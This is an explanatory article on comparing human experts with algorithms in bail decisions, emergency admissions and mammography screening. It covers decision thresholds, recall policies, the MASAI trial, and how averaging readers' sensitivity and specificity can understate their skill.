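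New York law limited this problem because it required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. But judges may still care about other things, so the researchers measured several. They found that using an algorithm that ranked defendants by their risk of failing to appear would have reduced every other category of crime, including violent crime. The algorithm could also keep nearly all of its advantage without jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did, and one version reduced racial disparities.

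Another of their tests didn't require a list of goals. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the case file, then replaced the judges' decisions with its predictions. Because it learned from the judges, it should have absorbed any priorities they consistently applied to the facts in the file. It did better than the judges. Evidently, something in their decisions that varied from case to case was making the results worse, which is hard to explain by priorities the judges held steadily.

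These tests can't cover goals that aren't recorded in court data. A judge might release a risky defendant because he is the only carer for his children, and that decision would count against her on every measured outcome. But such considerations could explain the whole gap only if they were common and favoured high-risk defendants over low-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues make a strong case that many of the judges' decisions were mistaken by the judges' own standards, though having to guess those standards weakens it.

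### Testing a whole range of priorities at once

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that requires much less guessing. The researcher specifies only which characteristics of a defendant may affect how bad the judge considers each error, such as age or the seriousness of the charge, and which matter only as evidence of risk. The test then checks whether any weighting of the errors that follows this rule could make the judge's decisions rational.

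In a hypothetical group of defendants, everyone is the same age and faces the same charge, but some have often missed court dates and others never have. If this history matters only as evidence of risk, as the researcher assumes, the judge should apply the same risk cutoff to everyone in the group, however she weighs the different errors.

Suppose she sees 100 defendants with a history of missed dates and releases 50, of whom 25 fail to appear. The 50 she released had an average risk of 50%, so her cutoff must be at least that high. She also sees 100 defendants with clean records. She releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear, and jails 40. We can't observe what those 40 would have done, but a more lenient judge with comparable defendants releases 90 out of 100, and 9 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, there would be at most 19 failures per 100. The stricter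 judge released 6 of the 19, so at most 13 of the 40 people she jailed would have failed to appear, or about 33%. Her cutoff must therefore be at most 33%.

No cutoff is both above 50% and below 33%, so no cost ratio can justify this judge's decisions. Private information can't justify them either. She might learn from it which people are riskier than their files suggest, but if she reads it correctly, she still releases only people below her cutoff and jails only people above it, so each group's average risk must be on the same side of the cutoff as its members.

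When a judge's decisions are consistent, the same reasoning gives a range for how she weighs the two errors. If only 20% of the released defendants with a history of missed dates had failed to appear, her cutoff could be anywhere from 20% to 33%. She would then be treating a failure to appear as roughly two to four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. Unlike the estimate for radiologists, this range doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, but it can be wide.

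Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, meaning that no priorities in the permitted class can explain their decisions. Passing the test doesn't show that a judge predicts well, because a judge can make many mistakes without contradicting herself clearly enough for the test to detect. The result also depends on which characteristics are permitted. A judge who gives weight to another characteristic, such as whether the defendant has children at home, could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

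Anyone who defends a group of experts by citing their priorities can therefore be asked what those priorities are. Data can often refute the claim that the experts only weigh the two errors differently. If the claim is that they care about something else, that can usually be measured, or at least added to the list. The explanation is untestable only when the priorities may depend on anything at all, in which case it would excuse any decision.

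### Information that an algorithm lacks

An expert with a lower score may also know something that the algorithm does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested for this among emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract or send them home. The algorithm was a common risk score based on nine inputs, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' decisions contained any information about who needed to be in hospital that those inputs did not.

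Their test uses pairs of patients with the same or nearly the same inputs. If a physician admits one and discharges the other, the inputs can't be the reason. Either she noticed something else that mattered, or the difference was arbitrary. For each pair, the researchers swap the two decisions with a probability of one half. They then recalculate the total loss, and repeat the whole process many times. If the physicians had no additional information, their real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones, apart from chance.

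For example, suppose the physician admitted one patient and discharged the other in each of 10 pairs, and only one patient in each pair turned out to need a hospital bed. If she admitted the right patient in 9 of the 10 pairs, shuffling her decisions within the pairs would do at least as well only 11 times in 1,024, or about 1%. That would be good evidence that she used information missing from the score.

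This design can compare experts who weigh errors differently because swapping two decisions leaves the number of admissions unchanged. When the physician gets such a pair right, she makes no error, and when she gets it wrong, she makes one miss and one false alarm. Each pair adds either 0 or r + 1 to her weighted error, so the shuffled decisions rank in the same order whatever r is. Both very cautious and very relaxed physicians can pass, but being cautious isn't enough to pass.

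Alur and colleagues found strong evidence that the physicians were using information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. An expert can be less accurate overall and still add useful information, because she may handle the shared information badly but notice things missing from the file. The researchers illustrate this with an imagined expert who sees two relevant facts but registers only whether each is good or bad. An algorithm that measures one fact precisely can outperform her, even without access to the other.

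The test has limits. The physicians may have used facts that are in the medical record but not among the nine inputs, and a better algorithm could use those too. Close matches are also not identical, so some of what looks like private knowledge may come from small differences in the inputs. The researchers derive a bound on how often this could mislead them. Even if physicians pass the test, letting them overrule the score may not improve a hospital's results. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) points out that full automation may not be the best choice in radiology if radiologists have information that the AI doesn't, but that information helps only if they use it well.

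Some of what experts add to a decision is noise. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan's finding that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how much knowledge and how much noise bail judges add when they overrule an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it didn't have.

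## Mammography screening: recall targets, rare cancers and a randomized trial

Chan and colleagues assumed that each radiologist chooses her own threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. In breast cancer screening, health authorities partly set the threshold. Screening services invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually every one to three years. A radiologist then either clears the woman until her next screening or recalls her for further tests. Most women who are recalled do not have cancer.

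Cancer is so rare among these women that the recall rate almost determines a radiologist's specificity:

recall rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, they add at most 0.7 percentage points to the recall rate, and the rest is false alarms. A radiologist who has to keep her recall rate below 5% therefore needs a specificity of about 95% or higher, however much she worries about missing a cancer.

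### Recall rates as policy

Under the United Kingdom's national standards, a recall rate below 9% at a woman's first screening is acceptable, and one below 7% is achievable. The rate in Northern Ireland was 5.1%, according to HSCNI's *BSP Annual Report 2023/24* (2026), and its four screening units ranged from 3.7% to 6.3%. Limits for later screenings are usually stricter, because radiologists can compare the new images with old ones. An older draft of the English standards, *Breast Consolidated Standards*, set the acceptable limit at 10% for first screenings and 7% for later ones.

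The Dutch programme aims for a recall rate of only 2%, and its actual rate in 2018 was 2.23%, according to *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022). The United States has no national programme, and the American College of Radiology has long treated rates from 5% to 12% as acceptable. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2003 international comparison in which recall rates at first screenings ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States.

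Researchers don't agree on the best recall rate either. A Dutch study reviewed by Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues found that recalling more than 4% of women mostly added false alarms. Another study favoured rates of about 5%, and a third favoured 10% for first screenings and 6.5% for later ones. Better data alone would not settle the question, because deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer detected is partly a value judgment.

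An invented example shows how such policies affect a radiologist's score. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, with a d′ of 2.8, about what recent Swedish screening results imply. One works to a false-alarm rate of 2% and the other to 10%. Each reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer.

| | Strict radiologist | Lenient radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 2.5% | 10.6% |
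| Cancers missed (of 70) | 16 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 9,930) | 199 | 993 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy if half the women had cancer | 87.6% | 91.8% |

The lenient radiologist raises about 70 more false alarms than the strict one for each extra cancer she finds. If both keep their usual thresholds, her accuracy is much lower than the strict radiologist's at normal prevalence, but higher in a test set where half the women have cancer. A developer could therefore make an AI system look good by comparing it with the lenient radiologist at normal prevalence, or with the strict one in that test set.

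### Google's comparison with British and American radiologists

An early study by McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on British and American mammograms whose outcomes were already known, and compared its answers with the decisions radiologists had made at the time. The British set was a random sample of 25,856 women screened at two London sites, of whom 414 were diagnosed with cancer within three years. The American set had 3,097 women from one academic medical centre, including everyone who had had a biopsy there. Within two years, 686 of the women in this set were diagnosed with cancer.

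| | Fall in false-alarm rate | Rise in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with US radiologists | 5.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Compared with UK radiologists | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |

If the British percentages apply to the whole sample, the system would have found about 11 more cancers and raised about 305 fewer false alarms than one radiologist working alone.

The system gives each mammogram a score, so the researchers had to choose a threshold for each comparison, which they did using separate images. For the American radiologists, they chose a threshold meant to beat them on both sensitivity and specificity. For the first of the two British radiologists who read each mammogram, they aimed for higher specificity without lower sensitivity. For the second British radiologist, and for the final decision after both had read the images, they aimed only for the system to be no worse on either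 measure.

A different threshold can't explain why both kinds of error fell, so the system's curve must pass above the radiologists' average operating point in both countries. But the threshold determines how much each error falls. In the American data, a stricter threshold might have produced a larger fall in false alarms and no rise in sensitivity, while a more lenient one might have produced a larger rise in sensitivity and no fall in false alarms. The 9.4 points therefore depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

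The gap may also exaggerate the difference in skill. A later reanalysis questions how the study averaged its readers. The radiologists were also doing a somewhat different job from the system. They were deciding whether a woman needed tests now, while the study counted any cancer diagnosed in the next two or three years, including some that may not have been visible yet. In Britain, a radiologist also knows that a colleague will read the same images and that disagreements go to arbitration. Her answer alone doesn't decide what happens to the patient, so the comparison with the final decision is more relevant to British screening. In that comparison, the researchers didn't aim to show that the system was better.

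McKinney and colleagues also ran a reader study, in which six American radiologists read 500 mammograms under test conditions. The system's AUC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, was 11.5 points higher than the average radiologist's. But unlike the comparison with past clinical decisions, this study depends on radiologists working as well in a test as they do with patients.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

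Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested that assumption at a large American hospital. They gave 100 old mammograms invented patient names and added them to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. They were added so gradually that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. At least nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

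The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the test. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

Evans and colleagues attribute the change to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Earlier experiments had found that the effect comes mainly from a change of threshold, because people who rarely see a target become less willing to report an ambiguous one. By the signal detection formulas, the threshold c was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the test, so the radiologists were more willing to recall women in the test. But d′ also rose, from 1.4 to 1.8. If only the threshold had moved, catching 88% of the cancers would have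 raised the false-alarm rate to about 42%. The rise in d′ could be chance, since there were only 50 cancers, or the radiologists may have searched more thoroughly when they expected to find something.

Like the doctors with the 1,000 lesions, a radiologist who knew both prevalences and gave missed cancers and false alarms the same relative weight in both settings would have moved her cutoff. The move here would have been roughly three standard deviations, but these radiologists moved theirs by less than half a standard deviation. So they were either slow to adjust or much more reluctant to miss a cancer in a real patient than in a test.

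*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a larger change in Sweden. Three other radiologists read 758 mammograms from normal screening, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They didn't know how many cancers there were, and had no earlier images or patient history. They first read the set without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI system's scores and marks. The table shows how many mammograms each group flagged as abnormal, before the discussions that decided on recall.

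| | Cancers flagged (of 379) | False alarms (of 379) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in original screening | 241 | 17 | 79.6% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 318 | 126 | 75.3% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 295 | 57 | 81.4% |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 | 82.5% |

The AI was three points more accurate than the radiologists who made the original decisions and seven points more accurate than those who took the test. An earlier study had set its threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in normal screening. That threshold stayed the same in the test, but the radiologists apparently responded to the large number of cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many there were and, without realizing it, became more willing to flag mammograms.

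The AI found 20 more cancers than the original radiologists, with two fewer false alarms, so its lead over them doesn't come from the choice of threshold. The study radiologists found 57 more cancers than the AI but also raised 111 more false alarms. Which of these two results is better depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and on the prevalence of cancer.

Here too, a change of threshold explains only part of the radiologists' behaviour, although in this case their apparent skill fell. Their d′ was 1.4 in the test, compared with 2.0 for the original radiologists. The missing history and earlier images probably contributed to the difference, and the two groups were different people. With the AI's help, the study radiologists moved toward its threshold, and their final recall decisions caught 23 fewer cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms than without it.

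### Five radiologists with fewer recalls to give

Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues changed the recall rate directly. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 Australian mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall any number of women in the first session, at most 30 (15%) in the second and at most 20 (10%) in the third. The table gives the median radiologist's sensitivity and specificity, and the other figures are calculated from these.

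| | No limit | 15% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Specificity | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| Cancers missed (of 20) | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| False alarms (of 180) | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| d′ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The stricter limit raised accuracy by ten points and more than doubled the number of missed cancers. The readers' d′ hardly changed, as one would expect if the limits affected only the threshold.

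Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues describe the results as reduced performance, partly because the median AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The method probably caused that fall. The radiologists rated their confidence only for mammograms they recalled, so with a 10% limit the ratings didn't show how they ranked the other 90%. The AUC then comes close to balanced accuracy, as with the dermatologists' single operating points in the 2016 contest. At the 10% limit, both are 0.75.

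With no limit on recalls, the five radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women, far more than the 10% that Australian guidance suggests for a first screening. The researchers suggest this was because no real patient would have to come back, the radiologists may have expected a test set to contain many cancers, and they lacked the earlier images that often show a suspicious area to be harmless.

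A laboratory study also underestimated how many cancers a national screening programme would detect. Sechopoulos and colleagues explain that the Netherlands chose its 2% recall target after a study in which radiologists read a selected set of mammograms. The study predicted 4.52 detected cancers per 1,000 women. In 2011, with recall at 2.14%, the programme found 6.3 per 1,000, about 40% more. The researchers think the laboratory setting may explain the gap, although the programme had also just switched from film to digital mammography.

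A reader study can therefore misrepresent both a radiologist's recall threshold and her skill. The higher prevalence of cancer in a test tends to make radiologists readier to recall. They can also look less skilled than they are in practice because information is missing, or more skilled because they search more attentively. Comparing AUCs or matching sensitivity afterwards corrects only for the change in threshold.

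Sechopoulos and colleagues designed a study to measure radiologists' ROC curves during normal work. They gave 21 Dutch screening radiologists a tablet showing a bar that ran from "normal" to "malignant". After reading each mammogram, the radiologist swiped the bar at the point that matched their level of suspicion, and a webcam recorded the case number. This added about 8% to reading time in a pilot and produced 42,215 ratings. Once the researchers know which women developed cancer in the following two years, they can use these ratings of real patients, at the real prevalence of cancer, to estimate how many more cancers a higher recall rate would find.

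### A trial with 105,934 women

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in actual screening rather than on test sets. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned women at four screening sites to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to finish their own reading before turning on the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless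 the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years. These include cancers the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that weren't visible at the time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and the numbers of interval cancers in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

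| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers than screening without it, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity was also higher with AI support, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.031).

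The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, though some coverage suggests it did. ecancer reports that AI support reduced them by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's aim was to show that AI support was not much worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The results rule out an increase that large. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

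The 20% margin is itself a judgement about how many additional interval cancers are acceptable in exchange for fewer readings. At the standard group's rate, it would allow about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women for about 920 fewer readings, or roughly one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. Stating the margin lets people see this trade-off, even if some would reject it.

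The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because the AI group had more cancers in total, with 420 found at screening or as interval cancers, compared with 355 in the standard group. If the extra 76 cancers found at screening would all have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Chance may account for some of the difference, but many of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms after more than two years, or never.

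Finding a cancer years earlier may save a woman's life, but some cancers would never have harmed her, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. The types of cancer found are fairly encouraging. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra detections were useful, because early detection ought to leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

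### Why the trial avoids much of the scoring problem

MASAI counted cancers found, interval cancers and false alarms separately, so readers didn't have to decide beforehand how bad a missed cancer is relative to a false alarm. Anyone who thinks missing one of the extra 76 cancers is at least a tenth as bad as a false alarm should prefer the AI group's results. If only the 11 fewer interval cancers count as a benefit, the threshold is still only about 0.6 times as bad, although that figure is very uncertain. Had AI support found more cancers but caused many more recalls, readers would have had to weigh the two errors to decide, and could have applied their own weights with a measure such as net benefit.

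The radiologists were also making real decisions, at the normal prevalence of cancer and under the programme's usual recall policy. Randomization made the two groups of women comparable, and the same 16 radiologists read for both, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They knew which group they were reading, which could have affected their thresholds, but this matters less when the outcome is a cancer diagnosed later. A radiologist who became more cautious in the AI group would have raised more false alarms or found more cancers, and the trial counted both.

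Hernström and colleagues made use of the prevalence effect in the trial. They explain that they showed radiologists the risk scores to make them more cautious about clearing high-risk mammograms and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. Radiologists who give missed cancers and false alarms a fixed relative weight should act this way, since a suspicious shadow is more likely to be cancer in a mammogram with a high score. But showing the scores only helps if they are reliable. Radiologists could find it harder to spot an interval cancer with a low score because they don't expect one, and for most mammograms no second radiologist would look.

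### Radiologists with AI, not AI against radiologists

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall. ecancer quotes Jessie Gommers, the first author, as saying that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Radiologists often decided against recalling women whom the software had rated as high risk. The software put 7.2% of mammograms in its highest risk category, more than three times the share of women recalled. The instructions favoured recall for women with the very highest scores, but radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them.

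If the software alone had recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would therefore have had a much higher recall rate and many more false alarms. A stricter threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the trial can't show how many cancers the software would then have found. The trial also can't separate the effects of the marks, the risk scores and the change from two readings to one.

Another Swedish study compared AI with radiologists more directly. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, did about as well as two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which AI and one radiologist found 4–5% more cancers than double reading. Two radiologists discussed the mammograms that scored above the software's threshold. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger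 gain may come from different software or from how its radiologists used the AI while reading.

MASAI's result may also depend on the trial's setting. Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards, those in the trial were mostly experienced, and all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines. In a smaller Spanish study that compared AI-supported screening with earlier screening, recall rose from 6.2% to 6.6% and detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women. That is about 1.7 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, a good trade-off by most standards, but radiologists there read every mammogram twice, so their workload did not fall. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening.

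## What happens when experts with different thresholds are averaged

In many comparisons of doctors and AI, researchers average the doctors' sensitivities and, separately, their specificities, then plot the result as a single point beside the AI system's ROC curve. If the doctors use different thresholds, that point understates their skill.

### Two readers with the same skill

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, so that for each of them the signals for healthy and diseased patients lie two standard deviations apart. One flags patients readily and the other is strict.

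| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 95.5% | 61.8% | 2.0 |
| Strict radiologist | 61.8% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| Average of the two | 78.7% | 78.7% | 1.6 |
| Either radiologist, if she moved to 78.7% specificity | 88.6% | 78.7% | 2.0 |

An AI system with exactly the same skill would appear to find about 10 more cases in every 100 than the "average radiologist", at the same false-alarm rate. This happens because an ROC curve bulges toward the top left, so the midpoint between two points on it falls below the curve. *Human Versus Machine*, a 2021 methods paper, describes an extreme case in which, at every operating point, some doctor is slightly better than the model, yet the doctors' average falls below the model's curve.

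The size of the error depends on how far apart the thresholds are. Averaging over readers whose thresholds vary has the same effect as adding noise to the signals of one reader with a fixed threshold. If the thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, the averages imply a skill of

d′ / √(1 + s²).

For readers with a d′ of 2 and thresholds centred midway between the two groups of patients, the average looks 1.4 points less sensitive than a real reader with the same specificity when s is 0.25. The gap grows to about 5 points when s is 0.5 and about 14 when s is 1. Recruiting more readers makes the average more precise but doesn't move it closer to the curve.

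Dermatologists' thresholds can differ by more than this. In MacLellan's study of melanoma, dermatologists had 96.6% sensitivity and 29.3% specificity, while in Menzies's study they had 61.8% sensitivity and 85.5% specificity. The d′ values are 1.28 and 1.36, so the two groups seem about equally skilled, although they saw different lesions. Averaging their results gives 79.2% sensitivity and 57.4% specificity, which implies a d′ of only 1.00.

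The average is still useful because, at any fixed cost ratio, it gives the expected result of sending each patient to a randomly chosen reader. If half the patients have the disease, both radiologists in the example are 78.7% accurate, while either would be 84.1% accurate with a threshold midway between the two groups. A hospital whose radiologists use these different thresholds for no good reason loses about five percentage points of accuracy, and a machine that applied the midway threshold to everyone would avoid the loss. But so would two radiologists who both used that threshold, so the gap doesn't show that the machine is better at recognizing disease.

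### Treating each reader as a separate study

Researchers who review diagnostic tests have long faced the same problem, because studies of a test often use different cutoffs. They deal with it by fitting a summary ROC curve to the studies' results. In 2020, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and his statistics professor, Lyle Palmer, proposed doing the same with doctors, treating each one as a separate study. Oakden-Rayner's *Docs are ROCs* explains the idea in plain language and cites methodologists who call conclusions based on simple averages indefensible.

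The method first converts each reader's sensitivity and specificity to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, where the ROC curve bends most. It then fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to the converted pairs to estimate how much the readers vary and how strongly sensitivity falls as specificity rises, giving more weight to readers who judged more cases. Converting the fitted values back to sensitivity and specificity gives a curve and a confidence region around it.

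For the two radiologists above, the log odds are 3.07 and 0.48. Their mean is 1.77, which converts back to 85.5% for both sensitivity and specificity. A reader with the same skill and 85.5% specificity would have a sensitivity of 82.7%, so averaging the log odds overstates sensitivity by about three points, while the simple average understated it by 10.

Summary curves also show uncertainty more accurately. A simple average usually pools all the readers' decisions as though one person had made them, so its confidence interval reflects the number of images but not the number of readers. This matters because four radiologists may not be representative of radiologists in general.

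Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied the method to several well-known AI studies. For the melanoma task in the 2017 study by Esteva and colleagues, the dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), while the network's AUC was 0.94. The study's average dermatologist was near the lower edge of the summary curve's confidence band, and by Oakden-Rayner's count only four dermatologists did worse than this average.

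That result reverses the usual reading of the study, but it is hard to reconcile with the individual results, since most of the dermatologists' points were below the network's curve. A curve through the middle of those points should also be below the network's curve in that part of the graph. The dermatologists' curve probably has a larger area because of parts of the graph where they had few points. The re-analysis is a good reason to distrust the average that Esteva and colleagues plotted, but weak evidence that the dermatologists were better than the network.

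Oakden-Rayner and Palmer raise the same problem with the mammography study by McKinney and colleagues. Averaging may explain some of the Google system's lead over radiologists' past clinical decisions. It is less likely to explain the system's lead in the separate reader study, which measured performance by AUC, a metric that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

### CheXNet and the F1 score

The re-analysis is more damaging for CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on 98,637 images with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They tested it on 420 images that four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience had also labelled. Neither the network nor the radiologists had the patients' histories or earlier X-rays.

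The researchers had no independent diagnosis for these patients. They scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and the network against the majority vote of each possible group of three. The radiologists' thresholds therefore affected the reference labels as well as their own readings. A radiologist who flags fainter shadows than her colleagues do is marked wrong each time they outvote her, even if the patient has pneumonia.

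In the first version of the paper, the network had an AUC of 0.828 on the 420 images, and the points for all four radiologists and for their average were below its curve. In a version from December 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared F1 scores instead. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084.

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out to

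F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Healthy patients whom the reader correctly clears don't appear in the formula.

A miss lowers F1 more than a false alarm does, because FP and FN have the same weight in the denominator but a miss also reduces TP. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that the size of this difference depends on the score itself. The denominator equals the number of diseased patients plus the number of flagged ones. Flagging one more patient, who has the disease with probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. That raises the score only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1 a classifier can reach.

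Setting that threshold equal to 1/(1 + r) gives the implied cost ratio:

r = 2/F1 − 1.

If CheXNet's best possible F1 score is 0.435, its ideal threshold under F1 is about 22%, which means a miss counts as 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is 4.2 for a reader whose best score is 0.387, and 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 therefore treats a missed pneumonia as less serious when the person reading the X-ray is better, which doctors would not accept. Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists act as if the ratio were 6.71, which corresponds to a threshold near 13%. A radiologist who kept to that threshold in a test scored on F1 would lose points for flagging too many patients.

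The threshold also depends on which other patients are in the test. Lipton and colleagues note that flagging someone with a 10% chance of disease can raise expected F1 if everyone else's chance is lower. In a large group where everyone else has a 50% chance, clearing that person gives a better expected F1, because the threshold rises to about a third. They also prove that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging everybody.

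Switching to F1 doesn't solve the averaging problem either. If 5% of patients have the disease, the cautious radiologist in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.21 and the strict one has 0.50, so their mean is 0.35. A machine with the same skill could reach 0.52 by using the threshold that maximizes F1.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's summary curve for the four CheXNet radiologists has an AUC of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83). They compare this with the network's AUC of 0.77, which is well inside that interval. At the average radiologist's specificity, Oakden-Rayner puts the plausible range of sensitivity at roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

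The 0.77 is probably the wrong figure for the comparison. It seems to come from a version of CheXNet that detected 14 diseases, which Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on different images with labels extracted by software. The 0.828 from the first version was measured on the same images the radiologists read, and it is at the very top of their interval. The network therefore looks better than it does in the re-analysis, but four radiologists are too few to show that it outperforms radiologists in general.

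### How common averaging is

Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomized studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. In 61 of them, the abstract described the AI as at least comparable to the clinicians. The median number of experts per study was four, and the reviewers rated 58 of the studies at high risk of bias. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, who cite this review, say that at least 70% of such studies report average sensitivity or specificity.

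Averages can also mix people with very different training. Only 36 of the 81 studies used experts exclusively, and Nagendran and colleagues warn that including non-experts can make an algorithm look better. Most of the mixed studies reported the experts' results separately, and some gave the figures for each clinician that a summary curve requires.

There seems to be no newer count of how many studies average their readers this way. A review of cancer models, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, found that 40 of 56 studies compared a model with clinicians. These comparisons used about 12 clinicians per model on average, and as many as 109. Twelve clinicians would usually be enough to fit a summary curve.

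### Objections to summary curves

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read most of the doctors' results off published graphs, which introduces small errors into their re-analysis. Oakden-Rayner also concedes that summary curves still underestimated performance in some simulations, and that they understate the uncertainty when every reader judges the same cases.

A more serious problem is that an AUC covers the whole graph, while doctors operate in only part of it. Few dermatologists would accept a sensitivity of 30%, so the curve's height there is a guess based on its assumed shape. *Human Versus Machine* raises a related objection to another method, which joins the outermost human points with straight lines and underestimates doctors wherever few of them operate. The paper adds that those regions may not matter much in a clinic, since doctors presumably have reasons for avoiding them. Comparing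 the curves only over the range the doctors cover would avoid most of this problem.

Readers may differ in skill as well as threshold. If they differ mainly in threshold, the more sensitive readers should be less specific, and a single curve describes them well. Chan and colleagues found the opposite among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia: those who flagged more patients also missed more cases. A single curve fitted to such a group would describe a level of skill that few of its members have.

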